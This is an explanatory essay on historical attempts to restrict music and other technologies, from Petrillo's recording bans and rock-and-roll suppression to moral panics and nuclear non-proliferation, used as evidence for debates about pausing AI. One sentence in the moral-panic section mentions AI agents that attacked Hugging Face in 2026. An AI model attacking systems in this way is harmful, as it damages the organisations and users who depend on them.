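Petrillo became president of the whole union in 1940 and spent the next two years bringing in prominent musicians who were still outside it. Famous soloists such as the violinist Jascha Heifetz did not belong to the AFM. Petrillo announced that AFM members would not perform with them unless they joined, and after the courts declined to intervene, more than a hundred leading soloists and many conductors did so. The Boston Symphony Orchestra had resisted unions for 61 years. Petrillo got the record company RCA Victor to stop recording it, kept it off the radio, barred union soloists and conductors from appearing with it, and threatened to blacklist concert halls that booked it. The orchestra gave in at the end of 1942, in return for a change in the union's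 hiring rules.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

On 1 August 1942 AFM members stopped making records and transcriptions (discs produced specially for radio stations). Leiter writes that Petrillo believed, as a general principle, that the production of musical recordings must end. Yet Petrillo told the union's 1942 convention that companies could continue if they guaranteed that the records would be used only in homes or by the armed forces. He said his real concern was radio stations. They bought only about 1% of records, but many filled their schedules with recorded music and employed no musicians. The offer had little practical value, because the courts had already ruled that a restriction to home use was unenforceable. Still, it suggests that he objected mainly to the commercial use of records in place of live musicians.

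The ban applied to the union's members, who by then included almost every professional instrumentalist in the country. Singers could still record because they did not belong to the AFM, and so could harmonica and ocarina players, whose instruments the union's rules did not cover. Petrillo allowed musicians to make recordings for the war effort. For the first month he also allowed transcriptions that a station would play once and then destroy, but he withdrew this exemption when his lawyers warned that it might be illegal.

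The companies had long known that a ban was likely, so they had stockpiled many unreleased recordings. They issued these gradually and reissued old records. They also recorded singers with vocal groups imitating instruments, until Petrillo warned the leading singers and they agreed to stop. A few "bootleg" records appeared under invented names such as Peter Piper, and others came from Mexico and Cuba. Britain was a more important source, but its musicians' union blocked exports of records to the United States.

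For a while the ban did the record companies little harm. Shellac, the resin used in records, came from India, and the war had cut the supply so sharply that the companies could not have pressed many more discs anyway. This probably helps explain why the dispute lasted so long.

The government tried repeatedly to end it:

- The Department of Justice sought an injunction under antitrust law. The courts refused because this was a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.
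- A Senate subcommittee questioned Petrillo in January 1943 and got him to promise negotiations. The union proposed a fee on each record, which the companies rejected.
- The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944, with talks to follow on how much employers should pay into a fund. The union refused.
- President Roosevelt asked Petrillo by telegram on 4 October 1944 to comply. Petrillo had once promised to lift the ban if Roosevelt requested it, but by then most companies had settled and he would not give the rest better terms.

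Roosevelt did not seize the industry, because he did not think the ban was unduly impeding the war effort. Most of the public sided with the government. In a Gallup poll in late summer 1942, 73% of people wanted legal action to stop Petrillo and 12% opposed it.

Competition between the companies ended the ban. Decca signed with the union in September 1943, after about 13 months, and most of the smaller companies gradually followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out another year, partly because they feared the union would demand similar payments from the radio networks affiliated with them. Meanwhile, Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The government also increased the supply of shellac, so a company with new music could sell more of it. When Heifetz left RCA Victor's exclusive roster and signed with Decca as well, Columbia and RCA Victor could see that other artists might follow.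 They settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

The new contracts eventually covered about 600 companies, which paid the union between a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record and five cents on a two-dollar one. The money went into a fund to hire musicians for live performances. This was an impressive victory, but the union gave up one of its main objectives to get it. Radio stations could still play records without paying performers, and the union gained no direct control over jukeboxes.

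### Why the ban held

The recording ban was a strike by musicians whom the record companies could not replace. Good orchestral players take years to train, and Petrillo had brought nearly all of them into one union before he acted. A comparable action in AI would be chipmakers refusing to supply AI developers, or leading researchers refusing to work for them. Petrillo's earlier ban in Chicago was much weaker because it covered only one city, and a refusal by AI researchers in one country could be weak for the same reason.

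Competition helped Petrillo because companies could get ahead of their rivals by settling with him, but in a pause on AI development, a company would get ahead by breaking the agreement. Musicians wanted work and a share of the profits, so the companies could end the dispute by paying a few cents a record, but payment would not satisfy people who want to prohibit superintelligence because they fear extinction.

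The 1942 ban is therefore weak evidence for either side of the AI debate. It doesn't show that abolishing recording was impossible, because Petrillo settled for something else. Nor does it show that a union could have kept new records off the market indefinitely. Stations kept playing the records they already owned throughout the ban, much as people could keep running open-weight models after a ban on training.

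### The 1948 ban and the laws against the union

Congress responded by restricting the union's methods. The Lea Act of 1946 made it a crime to force broadcasters to hire more people than they needed, and it ended the practice of paying union "standbys" who did not play. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a much broader labour law, banned employers from paying into a welfare fund that a union alone controlled. The AFM's royalty fund was one of these, and the contracts behind it expired on 31 December 1947.

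Petrillo called a second recording ban from 1 January 1948. The companies had again stockpiled recordings, and the dispute lasted until mid-December. Congress had ended the union's control of the fund, so the settlement kept the companies' royalty payments but placed the money under an independent trustee, who spent it on free public concerts.

### The synthesizer motion of 1982

In 1982 the Central London branch of the UK Musicians' Union proposed a motion to ban synthesizers and drum machines to protect working musicians' jobs. The motion never became national policy, though people sometimes describe it as a ban by the union.

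A ban would have been difficult to enforce even if the whole union had adopted it. Record companies in 1942 needed an orchestra to make an orchestral record, but in 1982 a synthesizer player could imitate a string section. People outside the union could also buy and use the instrument. Musicians who object to generative AI have a similar problem. TechRadar reports that the music generator Suno admits training on essentially all the music files on the internet, so a recording strike now would withhold only new songs.

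## What happened when authorities tried to suppress rock and roll?

Rock and roll became popular with American teenagers in the mid-1950s, and officials in several countries tried to stop people from playing it, hearing it or dancing to it. Most of these attempts failed. Unlike the musicians' recording strikes, in which players withheld work that record companies needed, these bans targeted music that performers were eager to supply. American restrictions were mostly local, legally weak and brief, so their failure is weak evidence of what a determined state could do. The Soviet Union and East Germany provide better evidence because they controlled the concert halls and record factories and could imprison people for copying a record, yet both eventually licensed rock. The Taliban in Afghanistan, who object to nearly all music, have come much closer to suppressing it.

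### City bans in the United States

On 2 June 1956, about 200 teenagers in Santa Cruz, California, were dancing to the saxophonist Chuck Higgins when the police stopped the show. By Monday the police chief had banned rock and roll throughout the city. Reporters from elsewhere called his department in large numbers, and high school students protested at the district attorney's office. According to Mental Floss's *The Racist Origins of Santa Cruz, California's Rock ‘n’ Roll Ban*, the city manager announced that week that only obscene dancing was forbidden. Santa Cruz depended on tourism, and he may have worried that families would holiday elsewhere.

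The general ban ended within days, but narrower measures at the civic auditorium lasted longer. Its manager barred Higgins from ever playing there again and cancelled a July concert by Fats Domino, who he said attracted the wrong type of crowd. Both musicians were black. On 28 August the city council gave the manager the right to halt any dance he considered immoral, according to California Sun's *Santa Cruz had a Footloose moment in 1956*.

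Other cities also relied on their power over public places, which did not stop people from buying rock and roll records and playing them at home. Time's *Rock 'n' Roll* reports that the mayor of Asbury Park, New Jersey, banned the music from the city's dance halls after a riot put 25 teenagers in hospital. San Antonio removed it from the jukeboxes at municipal swimming pools. Jersey City withdrew permission to use its stadium three days before a Bill Haley concert, although the promoter had promised that nobody would dance. Greenblatt's *JERSEY CITY BANS ROCK’N’ROLL* adds that the stadium later hosted hundreds of rock concerts, including ones by Kiss and Alice Cooper.

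### Radio, jukeboxes and segregationists

Radio was easier to control than dancing, because a city had only a few stations and each had a licence to protect. In 1955 a commission on juvenile delinquency in Houston circulated a list of 30 records it wanted off the air. The list, printed in Variety (1955), included records by Ray Charles, B. B. King, Etta James and Elvis Presley. As many as 11 people monitored the local stations and complained to the manager of any station that played a listed record. All nine stations cooperated, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Houston Claims Success in Anti-Rock and Roll Campaign*.

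This was probably the most effective American campaign, though the claim that it cleared most of the offending songs from the air came from the head of the committee that ran it. The campaign depended on voluntary cooperation and covered broadcasts in one city, and a year later Presley was a national star.

Publicity could also help a record. In 1954 the sexual lyrics of Hank Ballard's "Work With Me Annie" offended many adults. Levine writes in *You can't control that rock 'n' roll* that the attention made the song more popular, and it spent seven weeks at the top of the rhythm and blues chart. That year, police in Memphis and in Long Beach, California, confiscated jukeboxes because they held suggestive records.

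Segregationists also objected that the music brought black and white teenagers together. Asa Carter, who founded the North Alabama Citizens Council, campaigned to get "immoral records" out of jukeboxes. By 1955 the country had more than half a million jukeboxes, and their operators did not want to give up profitable hits. PopMatters' *The Rise of Rock ‘n’ Roll Nation and the Far Right Reaction* concludes that the campaign largely failed. Citizens' councils had more success with the Louisiana legislature, which prohibited interracial dancing and entertainment in 1956.

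In April 1956 some of Carter's followers attacked Nat King Cole, a black singer of gentle ballads, during a concert for a white audience in Birmingham, Alabama. Cole could not finish the show, but he performed for a black audience later that evening. Bhamwiki's *1956 Nat King Cole assault* says that three of the attackers received 180 days in jail for assault and battery. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *North Alabama Citizens Council Defendants* gives the conviction as conspiracy to commit a misdemeanour, a much less serious offence than the original charge of assault with intent to murder. Times Higher Education's *Racial harmony and discord*, a review of Brian Ward's history of the period, judges that the southern campaigns against rock and roll were as ineffectual as white resistance to the civil rights movement.

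### The prosecution of Alan Freed

Alan Freed, a New York disc jockey, did as much as anyone to make rock and roll popular with white teenagers. On 3 May 1958 he presented a show at the Boston Arena, where police repeatedly made him stop the music and get dancers back to their seats. Freed told the audience that the police did not seem to want them to have any fun, and fighting broke out. Newspapers reported stabbings, robberies and rapes. But according to the New England Historical Society's *Rock ‘N Roll Banned in Boston After Alan Freed Causes ‘Riot’*, police made only two arrests, and one report of the "riot" described incidents far from the arena.

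Boston's mayor then banned rock and roll shows organised by outside promoters. Jackson's biography of Freed, *Big Beat Heat* (1991), quotes the mayor as saying he was "not against rock and roll as such". When and Where in Boston's *Big Beat Rock ‘n’ Roll Concert ends in a riot* describes the ban as temporary. Freed's tour collapsed anyway. Police in New Haven blocked his concert there, and a judge ruled that they had not exceeded their authority. The head of New Jersey's National Guard cancelled another concert, due to be held in one of the Guard's armouries (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1958).

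A grand jury indicted Freed on 8 May under a Massachusetts law against anarchy, and six days later he was indicted again for inciting a riot. An associate said he could have gone to prison for 20 years. His radio station, WINS, fired him on the day of the first indictment but let him say he had resigned. Another New York station, WABC, hired him within weeks at about $40,000 a year. In March 1959 the prosecutors dropped the anarchy charge, and in November they asked the judge to shelve the riot charge after Freed pleaded no contest. The witnesses had scattered across the country, and the police captain leading the investigation had died. Freed never stood trial, but 18 months of litigation left him with huge legal bills.

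That same month a committee of the House of Representatives, which had been investigating rigged television quizzes, turned to payola, the practice of paying disc jockeys to play records. Such payments long predated rock and roll. Jackson traces them to 1863, when a composer gave a singing group part of the royalties on a song. By 1959 more than 600 labels were releasing pop and rock records, and small companies often paid to get theirs heard. ASCAP, which collected royalties for songwriters but had largely missed out on those from rock, encouraged the inquiry.

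The historian John Hajduk, quoted in PopMatters, argues that the real target was the music. That seems plausible as an account of ASCAP's motives, but the corruption was real too. The law Congress passed in 1960 prohibited the payments but not the songs, and stations kept playing rock and roll.

Freed suffered far more than the music did. WABC asked him to swear that he had taken no payola. He refused because it would have been perjury, and the station dismissed him. The television presenter Dick Clark sold his interests in more than 30 music companies and kept his job at the same network. Broadcasting (1960) reported that a New York grand jury had charged eight men, including Freed, with taking a total of $116,580. The maximum penalty was a year in jail and a $500 fine on each count. Freed pleaded guilty in December 1962 and received a $300 fine and a six-month suspended sentence, according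 to Real Time 1960s. He spent the rest of his career at small stations and died at 43.

### Soviet records on X-ray film

The Soviet state ran the country's record industry, and musicians could not legally record without official approval. After the Second World War, the state suppressed jazz and songs by Russian émigrés, and later rock and roll. Officials considered even the tango and mambo too sensual. Stephen Coates, a British musician who has researched the period, told Michigan Public (2016) that they also banned the saxophone for a while.

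In 1946 two music lovers in Leningrad, Ruslan Bogoslovsky and Boris Taigin, worked out how to copy foreign records. National Geographic's *Inside the Covert World of Bootleg X-Ray Records* explains that the originals were contraband, often brought in by sailors. The copyists played a record on a gramophone beside a recording lathe, which cut the sound as a groove into a blank disc. They made the blanks from old X-ray film, which was soft enough to take a groove. Clinics gave the film away or sold it very cheaply because it was a fire hazard that they had to clear out at least once a year, according to Gateway to Russia's *How x-ray film was used for recording music in the USSR*. The copyists cut the film into a rough circle and burned the centre hole with a cigarette.

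Each disc held about three minutes of music on one side and took as long to make as to play. Coates told the New Statesman (2017) that some bootleggers had told him the results "sounded like sand". The discs also wore out quickly, but they cost about one rouble, while an official record cost five, according to the radiology department of Cincinnati Children's, an American hospital.

Nobody knows how many X-ray records people made. The hospital's account puts the number in the millions, whereas Coates told Dazed that the X-ray trade was "quite small compared with what came later". These statements could both be true. A million three-minute discs would take 50,000 hours to cut, or little more than a year of full-time work on 20 lathes. Copyists built their own lathes, and the trade lasted more than a decade across a very large country, so a total in the millions is possible, though that figure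 is not based on a count.

In the early 1950s, a court sentenced Bogoslovsky to three years and Taigin to five. Bogoslovsky returned to the trade after his release and went to prison again. In 1958 the government banned X-ray records. Officials broke up distribution networks and encouraged teenagers to watch for friends who shared illegal discs, but the trade continued underground for a few more years, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

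Tape recorders finally ended the trade in homemade bootleg records. They became publicly available in 1964, according to New East Digital Archive, and anyone who owned one could copy a whole concert without a lathe or a stack of film. In an interview for a documentary by Coates, part of which the radio station WFDD broadcast, the former bootlegger Rudy Fuchs recalled that he had tried a hand-made recording machine because there was no magnetic tape. The Soviet state had prosecuted people for making these crude records, but it allowed shops to sell tape recorders, which copied music much better and with less work.

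From the mid-1960s the Soviet authorities also promoted an approved alternative, "vocal-instrumental ensembles", which were professional groups with electric guitars whose songs and stage manner officials could vet. Amateur bands kept playing outside this system. In 1981 the Leningrad Rock Club gave some of them a legal stage, provided they submitted their lyrics for approval and performed under surveillance by the KGB, the security police. The state still censored rock, but by then the argument was about which bands it would tolerate.

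### East Germany's quota and its official dance

East Germany tried to replace Western music as well as restrict it. A decree of January 1958 required at least 60% of the music at public dances and on the radio to come from East Germany or other socialist countries. Bandleaders had to submit lists of what they had performed, but these were easy to falsify, and dance halls lost money if they drove customers away.

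The following year the state launched the Lipsi, a new dance in 6/4 time. It had a modern rhythm, but the partners danced as a couple and avoided the loose movements that officials disliked in rock and roll. Composers wrote Lipsi songs and the press promoted them, but the dance never caught on with teenagers. In 1959 young people marched through Leipzig, the city the dance was named after, chanting that they wanted Elvis Presley instead. Courts sentenced 15 of them to between six months and four and a half years in prison, far harsher penalties than an American city could impose on rock and roll fans.

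Policy then alternated between tolerance and repression. In the early 1960s the leadership hoped to win over the young, so the communist youth organisation sponsored guitar bands and the state record label issued a Beatles album. In October 1965 officials in Leipzig banned 54 of the district's 58 registered bands from performing. On 31 October perhaps 2,500 people gathered in the city centre, many of them plain-clothes police and party members sent to watch. The police broke up the gathering, arrested more than 260 people and sent about a hundred of them to work in open-cast coal mines for several weeks. In December the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, asked whether East Germans really had to copy the monotonous "yeah, yeah, yeah" from the West.

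This crackdown led bands to break up or change their repertoire, and for several years a Leipzig teenager had far fewer chances to hear a local group. But it did not last either. After Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971, the state licensed rock bands again. Officials no longer tried to keep young people away from rock, but they controlled who could earn a living from it. Musicians auditioned before a panel, which decided whether they could perform and how much they could charge. Officials could still end a career by withdrawing the licence, as they did with the popular Klaus Renft Combo in 1975.

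### Why the music kept spreading

A ban on recorded music has to keep out almost every copy, because people can make more from a single one. The Soviet border was among the most closely guarded in the world, yet sailors brought in records. Music also came in by foreign radio. From 1955 the Voice of America, the US government's international station, broadcast a nightly jazz programme that people could hear across the Soviet Union. Most East Germans could receive West German stations. Soviet engineers jammed many broadcasts, but they concentrated on news in Russian and other Soviet languages.

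Once a song had arrived, the police could slow its spread on X-ray discs by arresting a few skilled producers, because making the discs took a lathe and someone who knew how to use it. Arrests had little chance of stopping tape, because any listener who owned a recorder could make copies. Suppose each owner of a tape makes one copy a week for a friend. One tape becomes 1,024 after ten weeks and more than a million after twenty. If the police seized half of all the tapes, they would set the process back by only a week. Real copying was slower, and the sound got worse with each generation, a limit that does not apply to digital files such as AI models.

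New music also came from many sources. American officials who persuaded one company to drop a record still faced hundreds of small labels looking for the next hit. Demand was wide enough to reward anyone who took the risk, and most of the people involved had no political aim and wanted only to dance or make a little money. A government that treats such people as enemies has to punish many otherwise law-abiding citizens, including the children of its own officials.

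Local officials often had reasons not to suppress rock and roll. Santa Cruz needed tourists, East German dance halls needed customers, and prosecutors in Boston had little to gain from pursuing a weak case for years. Communist governments could override such interests for a time, as East Germany's did in Leipzig in 1965, but each campaign took effort and made young people resentful. Licensing took less effort and gave officials some influence over what bands sang.

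Suppression still sent people to prison, wrecked careers and kept some black performers out of white venues. For years Soviet fans had to make do with scratchy three-minute discs, and most Soviet musicians who wanted to play rock in public had to wait or compromise. A government that only wanted to delay the music or keep it from large audiences could count some of this as success.

### The Taliban's music bans

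The Taliban, an Islamist movement, ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and retook the country in August 2021. They believe that Islam forbids musical instruments, but they permit unaccompanied religious chants. During their first period in power, they threatened shopkeepers who sold music cassettes with prison, searched cars, and hung tape from confiscated cassettes at checkpoints. Music stopped at weddings, which had employed many of the country's musicians. People kept listening in secret, and music returned to Kabul's radio and shops almost as soon as the Taliban fled in November 2001.

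Since 2021 the Taliban have again driven music out of most public life in Afghanistan. Many musicians fled or hid their instruments. The country's leading music school, the Afghanistan National Institute of Music, moved to Portugal with more than 270 students, staff and relatives. A law the Taliban published in August 2024 forbids drivers from playing music in their vehicles and women from singing in public. That month the ministry that enforces these rules said it had destroyed more than 21,000 musical instruments in a year.

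The Taliban have succeeded to this extent partly because they accept consequences that other governments would not. Santa Cruz backed down when its ban threatened the tourist trade, whereas the Taliban have accepted the loss of an entire profession and condemnation from abroad. Their enforcers also tend to share the belief behind the ban. Live music is also much easier to suppress than recorded music. A wedding band is loud, needs bulky instruments and depends on skills that take years to learn, so patrols can find it and new players cannot quickly replace those who leave. But many Afghans still keep songs on their phones and listen at home, and the Taliban could stop them only by searching phones one at a time.

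## Do past moral panics show that fears about AI are exaggerated?

Past moral panics are a reason to check alarming claims about AI carefully, especially claims about culture and children. Many adults in the 1950s believed that rock and roll would corrupt the young, and few people believe it now. Some writers expect today's fears about AI to look just as silly in time. But past panics are much weaker evidence about whether AI could cause a physical catastrophe, because some past alarms about new technologies turned out to be right.

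### What counts as a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to mods and rockers, two youth groups who fought at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Cohen thought the fights were no different from the brawls other young people had been having for years. In Cohen's account, a panic starts when people come to see a group or an event as a threat to society's values. The media exaggerate and simplify the threat, the public grows anxious, and editors, religious leaders and politicians propose remedies. The alarm then fades, though new laws may remain.

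In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about what some group does and what will follow from it.
- **Hostility:** they treat that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** a large part of society, or of some section of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportion:** the worry is greater than the actual harm would justify.
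- **Volatility:** the worry appears suddenly and tends to disappear just as fast.

A fear counts as a moral panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger. Calling the fear of AI a moral panic therefore assumes that the fear is exaggerated, which is what the two sides disagree about. The label by itself is not evidence. Past panics are evidence only if fears of AI resemble them in ways that people can check without first knowing how dangerous AI is.

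### Why technology panics recur

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to show how closely old worries resemble recent ones about phones and social media.

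Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. A new technology spreads quickly, and people blame it for something that already troubles them, such as teenage violence. They tend to assume it affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. Politicians then take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. They do so because standing up to an industry on behalf of children wins them good publicity.

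In the third stage, the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people. They first ask whether the new device harms children in general, and only later which children it harms and which uses are harmful. In the last stage, their results arrive too late to guide policy. By then the public has started worrying about a newer technology, and the cycle begins again.

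The think tank ITIF's podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) presents this research as an answer to "generations of fear mongers". Orben, however, thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology. Orben cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. In a later paper described by the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology companies use the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation.

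### The argument from past panics

The argument that AI is another case of this kind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People feared many earlier technologies, including novels, recorded sound and cinema.
2. Those fears proved unfounded.
3. Fears about AI resemble those earlier fears.
4. Fears about AI are therefore probably unfounded too.

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument that past panics show fears about AI are exaggerated. It describes a "tech panic cycle" in which fear stays low while few people know about a technology, then rises as campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm. Fear falls once the public uses the technology, and eventually people laugh at the panic. Nineteenth-century newspapers, for example,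 blamed novels for suicides. In 1916 Britain's Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of the increase in juvenile delinquency to films. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to algon33 in *the doomers were right*. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* more cautiously suggests that at least some current worries may fade, as worries about privacy did after portable cameras arrived.

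The argument is most persuasive as a warning about bias. Grady and Castro accept that some past concerns were legitimate, and that society sometimes avoided harm by adapting. They mainly want people to distrust the feeling that this time is different. The technology critic Tristan Harris once said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but newspapers at the time had accused bicycles of driving people insane. Some psychological evidence also points to such a bias. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience of an innovation makes people less likely to think it corrupts the young, but notes that this does not show any particular new technology to be safe.

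### Earlier fears that were right

Some of the fears commonly cited as false alarms were partly justified. Grady and Castro call musicians' fears of losing work to recordings "clearly unfounded", but sound film put about half of American theatre musicians out of work. Kings who worried that coffee houses would breed revolution were also partly right, since people did use them to organise politically.

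A bigger problem is that a list of panics leaves out the alarms that proved correct. In the 1920s, lead poisoning killed several workers at a factory making the lead additive for petrol, but the manufacturer insisted that car exhaust would not harm the public. Sutton recounts that Alice Hamilton of Harvard, who had treated industrial lead poisoning, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson disputed this. Many experts gave similar warnings at a hearing in 1925, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, but the phase-out did not begin until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, ran out in July 2021. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports a United Nations estimate that ending the fuel's use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

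Asbestos is a similar case. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. Hundreds of thousands of people have since died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the safety data were inadequate. In countries that allowed the drug, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

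These cases also expose a weakness in the tech panic cycle, because people can get used to a technology that isn't safe. Experts raised the alarm about leaded petrol, but the makers reassured people, and drivers went on buying it for decades. Someone looking back from 1950 could easily have counted the warnings as a false alarm.

Nobody has a fair count of true and false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner attempted part of one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They examined 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had cited as overreactions. In about a third, the risk was real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but a US government programme found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Only four were clear cases of governments regulating a danger that did not exist: the American response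 to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

This does not mean that most alarms are true. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it, which excludes many panics about popular culture and the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. An unsettled case may also turn out to be harmless. Their result mainly shows that people who collect false alarms are often careless about what they include.

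Even if a fair count found that nine in ten past alarms were false, and fears about AI were therefore "probably unfounded", as the argument concludes, there would still be a 10% chance that they were right. Scher and colleagues would halt development over a 10% chance of extinction. The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction of it had come true.

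### How closely fears about AI resemble the old ones

Looking for features that separate accurate predictions of disaster from inaccurate ones is a better method than counting. The podcasters Malcolm and Simone Collins try this in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety* and conclude that fears about AI may be misplaced. But the answer probably depends on the fear. Grady and Castro treat worries about art, student essays, sentient chatbots, unemployment and human extinction as parts of a single panic, though these have little in common except the technology.

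Fears that AI will cheapen art or make students lazy do resemble the fears about novels and cinema. They concern taste, morals and the young, and past critics have a poor record on those subjects. But their mistakes are weak evidence about whether software can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. Researchers can test for those abilities directly, much as Hamilton could point to patients with lead poisoning. Grady and Castro reassured readers in 2023 partly by saying that chatbots merely parrot existing text, which does not describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 well.

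The fear of extinction is harder to classify. It concerns a physical danger, but from systems that do not exist yet, so people who hold it have to rely partly on reasoning that nobody can test in advance. In that respect their case is weaker than Hamilton's was.

People who fear superintelligence also differ from the critics in past moral panics because they expect it to kill them as well as others. Orben notes that moral panics usually concern groups with little power, such as children, women or immigrants, and that the critics seldom think they are in danger themselves. Sousa worried about what the phonograph would do to amateur musicians, and the officials who banned rock and roll concerts worried about teenagers.

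Many of the people who worry about AI also helped to build it. Unfamiliarity may explain why a parent distrusts a chatbot, but it poorly explains the worries of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have worked on neural networks for decades. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, denied that it would harm the public. Yann LeCun has comparable experience and disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, so expertise does not settle the question, but it makes the comparison with parents who feared the radio less convincing.

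### Who gains from alarm

One reply is that AI developers may profit from frightening people. A warning that a product could overthrow civilisation also advertises how powerful it is, and expensive safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. Grady and Castro similarly complain that campaigners can attract donations by exaggerating. They note that a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky received nearly $15 million from one funder between 2016 and 2020, and that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and created a rival AI laboratory within a month.

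Record companies have used alarm as a business strategy. In *When new tech meets music, panic often follows* (Caplan, 2026), the sociologist David Arditi explains the argument of his book *Music Technology Panic Narratives Beyond Piracy*, which examines how these companies responded to new technologies from cassettes to TikTok. They told the public that sharing files was stealing from musicians, which helped them win changes in policy. Arditi thinks they mainly wanted to limit competition from free and independent music. In the early 2000s, they publicly blamed file-sharing for falling sales while telling one another in trade publications that they were competing with video games.

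Record companies usually adopted a new technology once they could make money from it. With AI, they first accused companies of infringing copyright by training on their music. Warner Music has since agreed to drop its lawsuit against the music generator Suno and license its artists' work to it. Warner will therefore earn money from a product that Arditi expects to undercut musicians' labour.

The parallel with AI developers is only partial, because record companies attacked technologies that helped their competitors, whereas AI companies are warning about their own products. Self-interest could explain why a large AI company would support rules that it can afford and its rivals cannot. It explains support for a ban much less well, since a ban would end the company's main business. Dario Amodei warns of catastrophe and opposes a halt. That position suits Anthropic commercially, but he could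 also hold it sincerely.

Companies have at least as strong a motive to play down danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited scientists and politicians to defend their products. Motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not determine whether a warning is true. Sousa, for example, stood to gain from the royalties he demanded, but composers really were going unpaid.

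### The school bans on ChatGPT

Schools' first reaction to ChatGPT fits the pattern of a moral panic fairly well. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and within weeks commentators were declaring the college essay dead. *AI in Education in the Media* (Sidorkin, 2025) recounts that by early 2023, school systems in New York City, Los Angeles and Seattle had blocked ChatGPT on their networks, and Australian states had barred it from public schools. A professor in Texas wrongly failed an entire class after ChatGPT responded that it had written their essays.

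New York reversed its ban on ChatGPT in schools in May 2023, and its schools chancellor attributed the ban to "knee-jerk fear". A Stanford study found that about the same share of high school students admitted cheating as before ChatGPT. The alarm arose suddenly, spread across several countries, exceeded any measurable harm and largely subsided within months.

But the concern had some basis. Students may not admit to cheating, and 2023 was too early to see much of the effect. By late 2024 more than half of university students were using generative AI, according to a newspaper report that Sidorkin cites, and journalists were still writing about a cheating crisis. The bans would have had little effect on cheating even if the fear had been entirely correct, because students could still use ChatGPT at home or on a phone.

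### A justified fear and a workable ban

People who compare fears about AI with past panics often confuse whether people were right to be afraid with whether a restriction could work. Past cases include every combination of answers to these two questions.

| | The restriction took hold | The restriction or campaign failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The fear was largely right** | Leaded petrol, though the worldwide phase-out took decades | Theatre musicians' campaign against sound film |
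| **The fear was largely wrong** | American crime and horror comics in the 1950s | City bans on rock and roll |

A government or an industry can suppress something for bad reasons, as happened with comics. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and in 1954 publishers responded to the outcry by adopting a strict code. It drove many publishers and illustrators out of the business and lasted in weakened form until 2011. Young people kept committing violent acts, so the code did not solve the problem that had prompted it. The theatre musicians, by contrast, were right about sound film but could not stop it.

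People disagree about AI on the same two questions. Amodei takes the danger seriously but says a halt is infeasible. Grady and Castro think the danger is exaggerated and urge legislators to wait, because they expect new laws to do real harm to the technology.

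## Which technologies have been held back, and what made the restrictions work?

Governments have restricted some technologies successfully. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s, and the world has almost stopped making the chemicals that did most damage to the ozone layer. The ban on biological weapons began badly, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme as it signed the treaty. Much of the difference in outcomes comes from how easily outsiders could detect a breach and how much a country lost by complying.

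### Nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons by 1963. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There are nine today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

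Kennedy had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending his efforts to ban nuclear tests. A better measure of restraint is how many countries considered building a bomb and did not. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a weapons programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its six warheads. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow. According to an article on the history website Bunk, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

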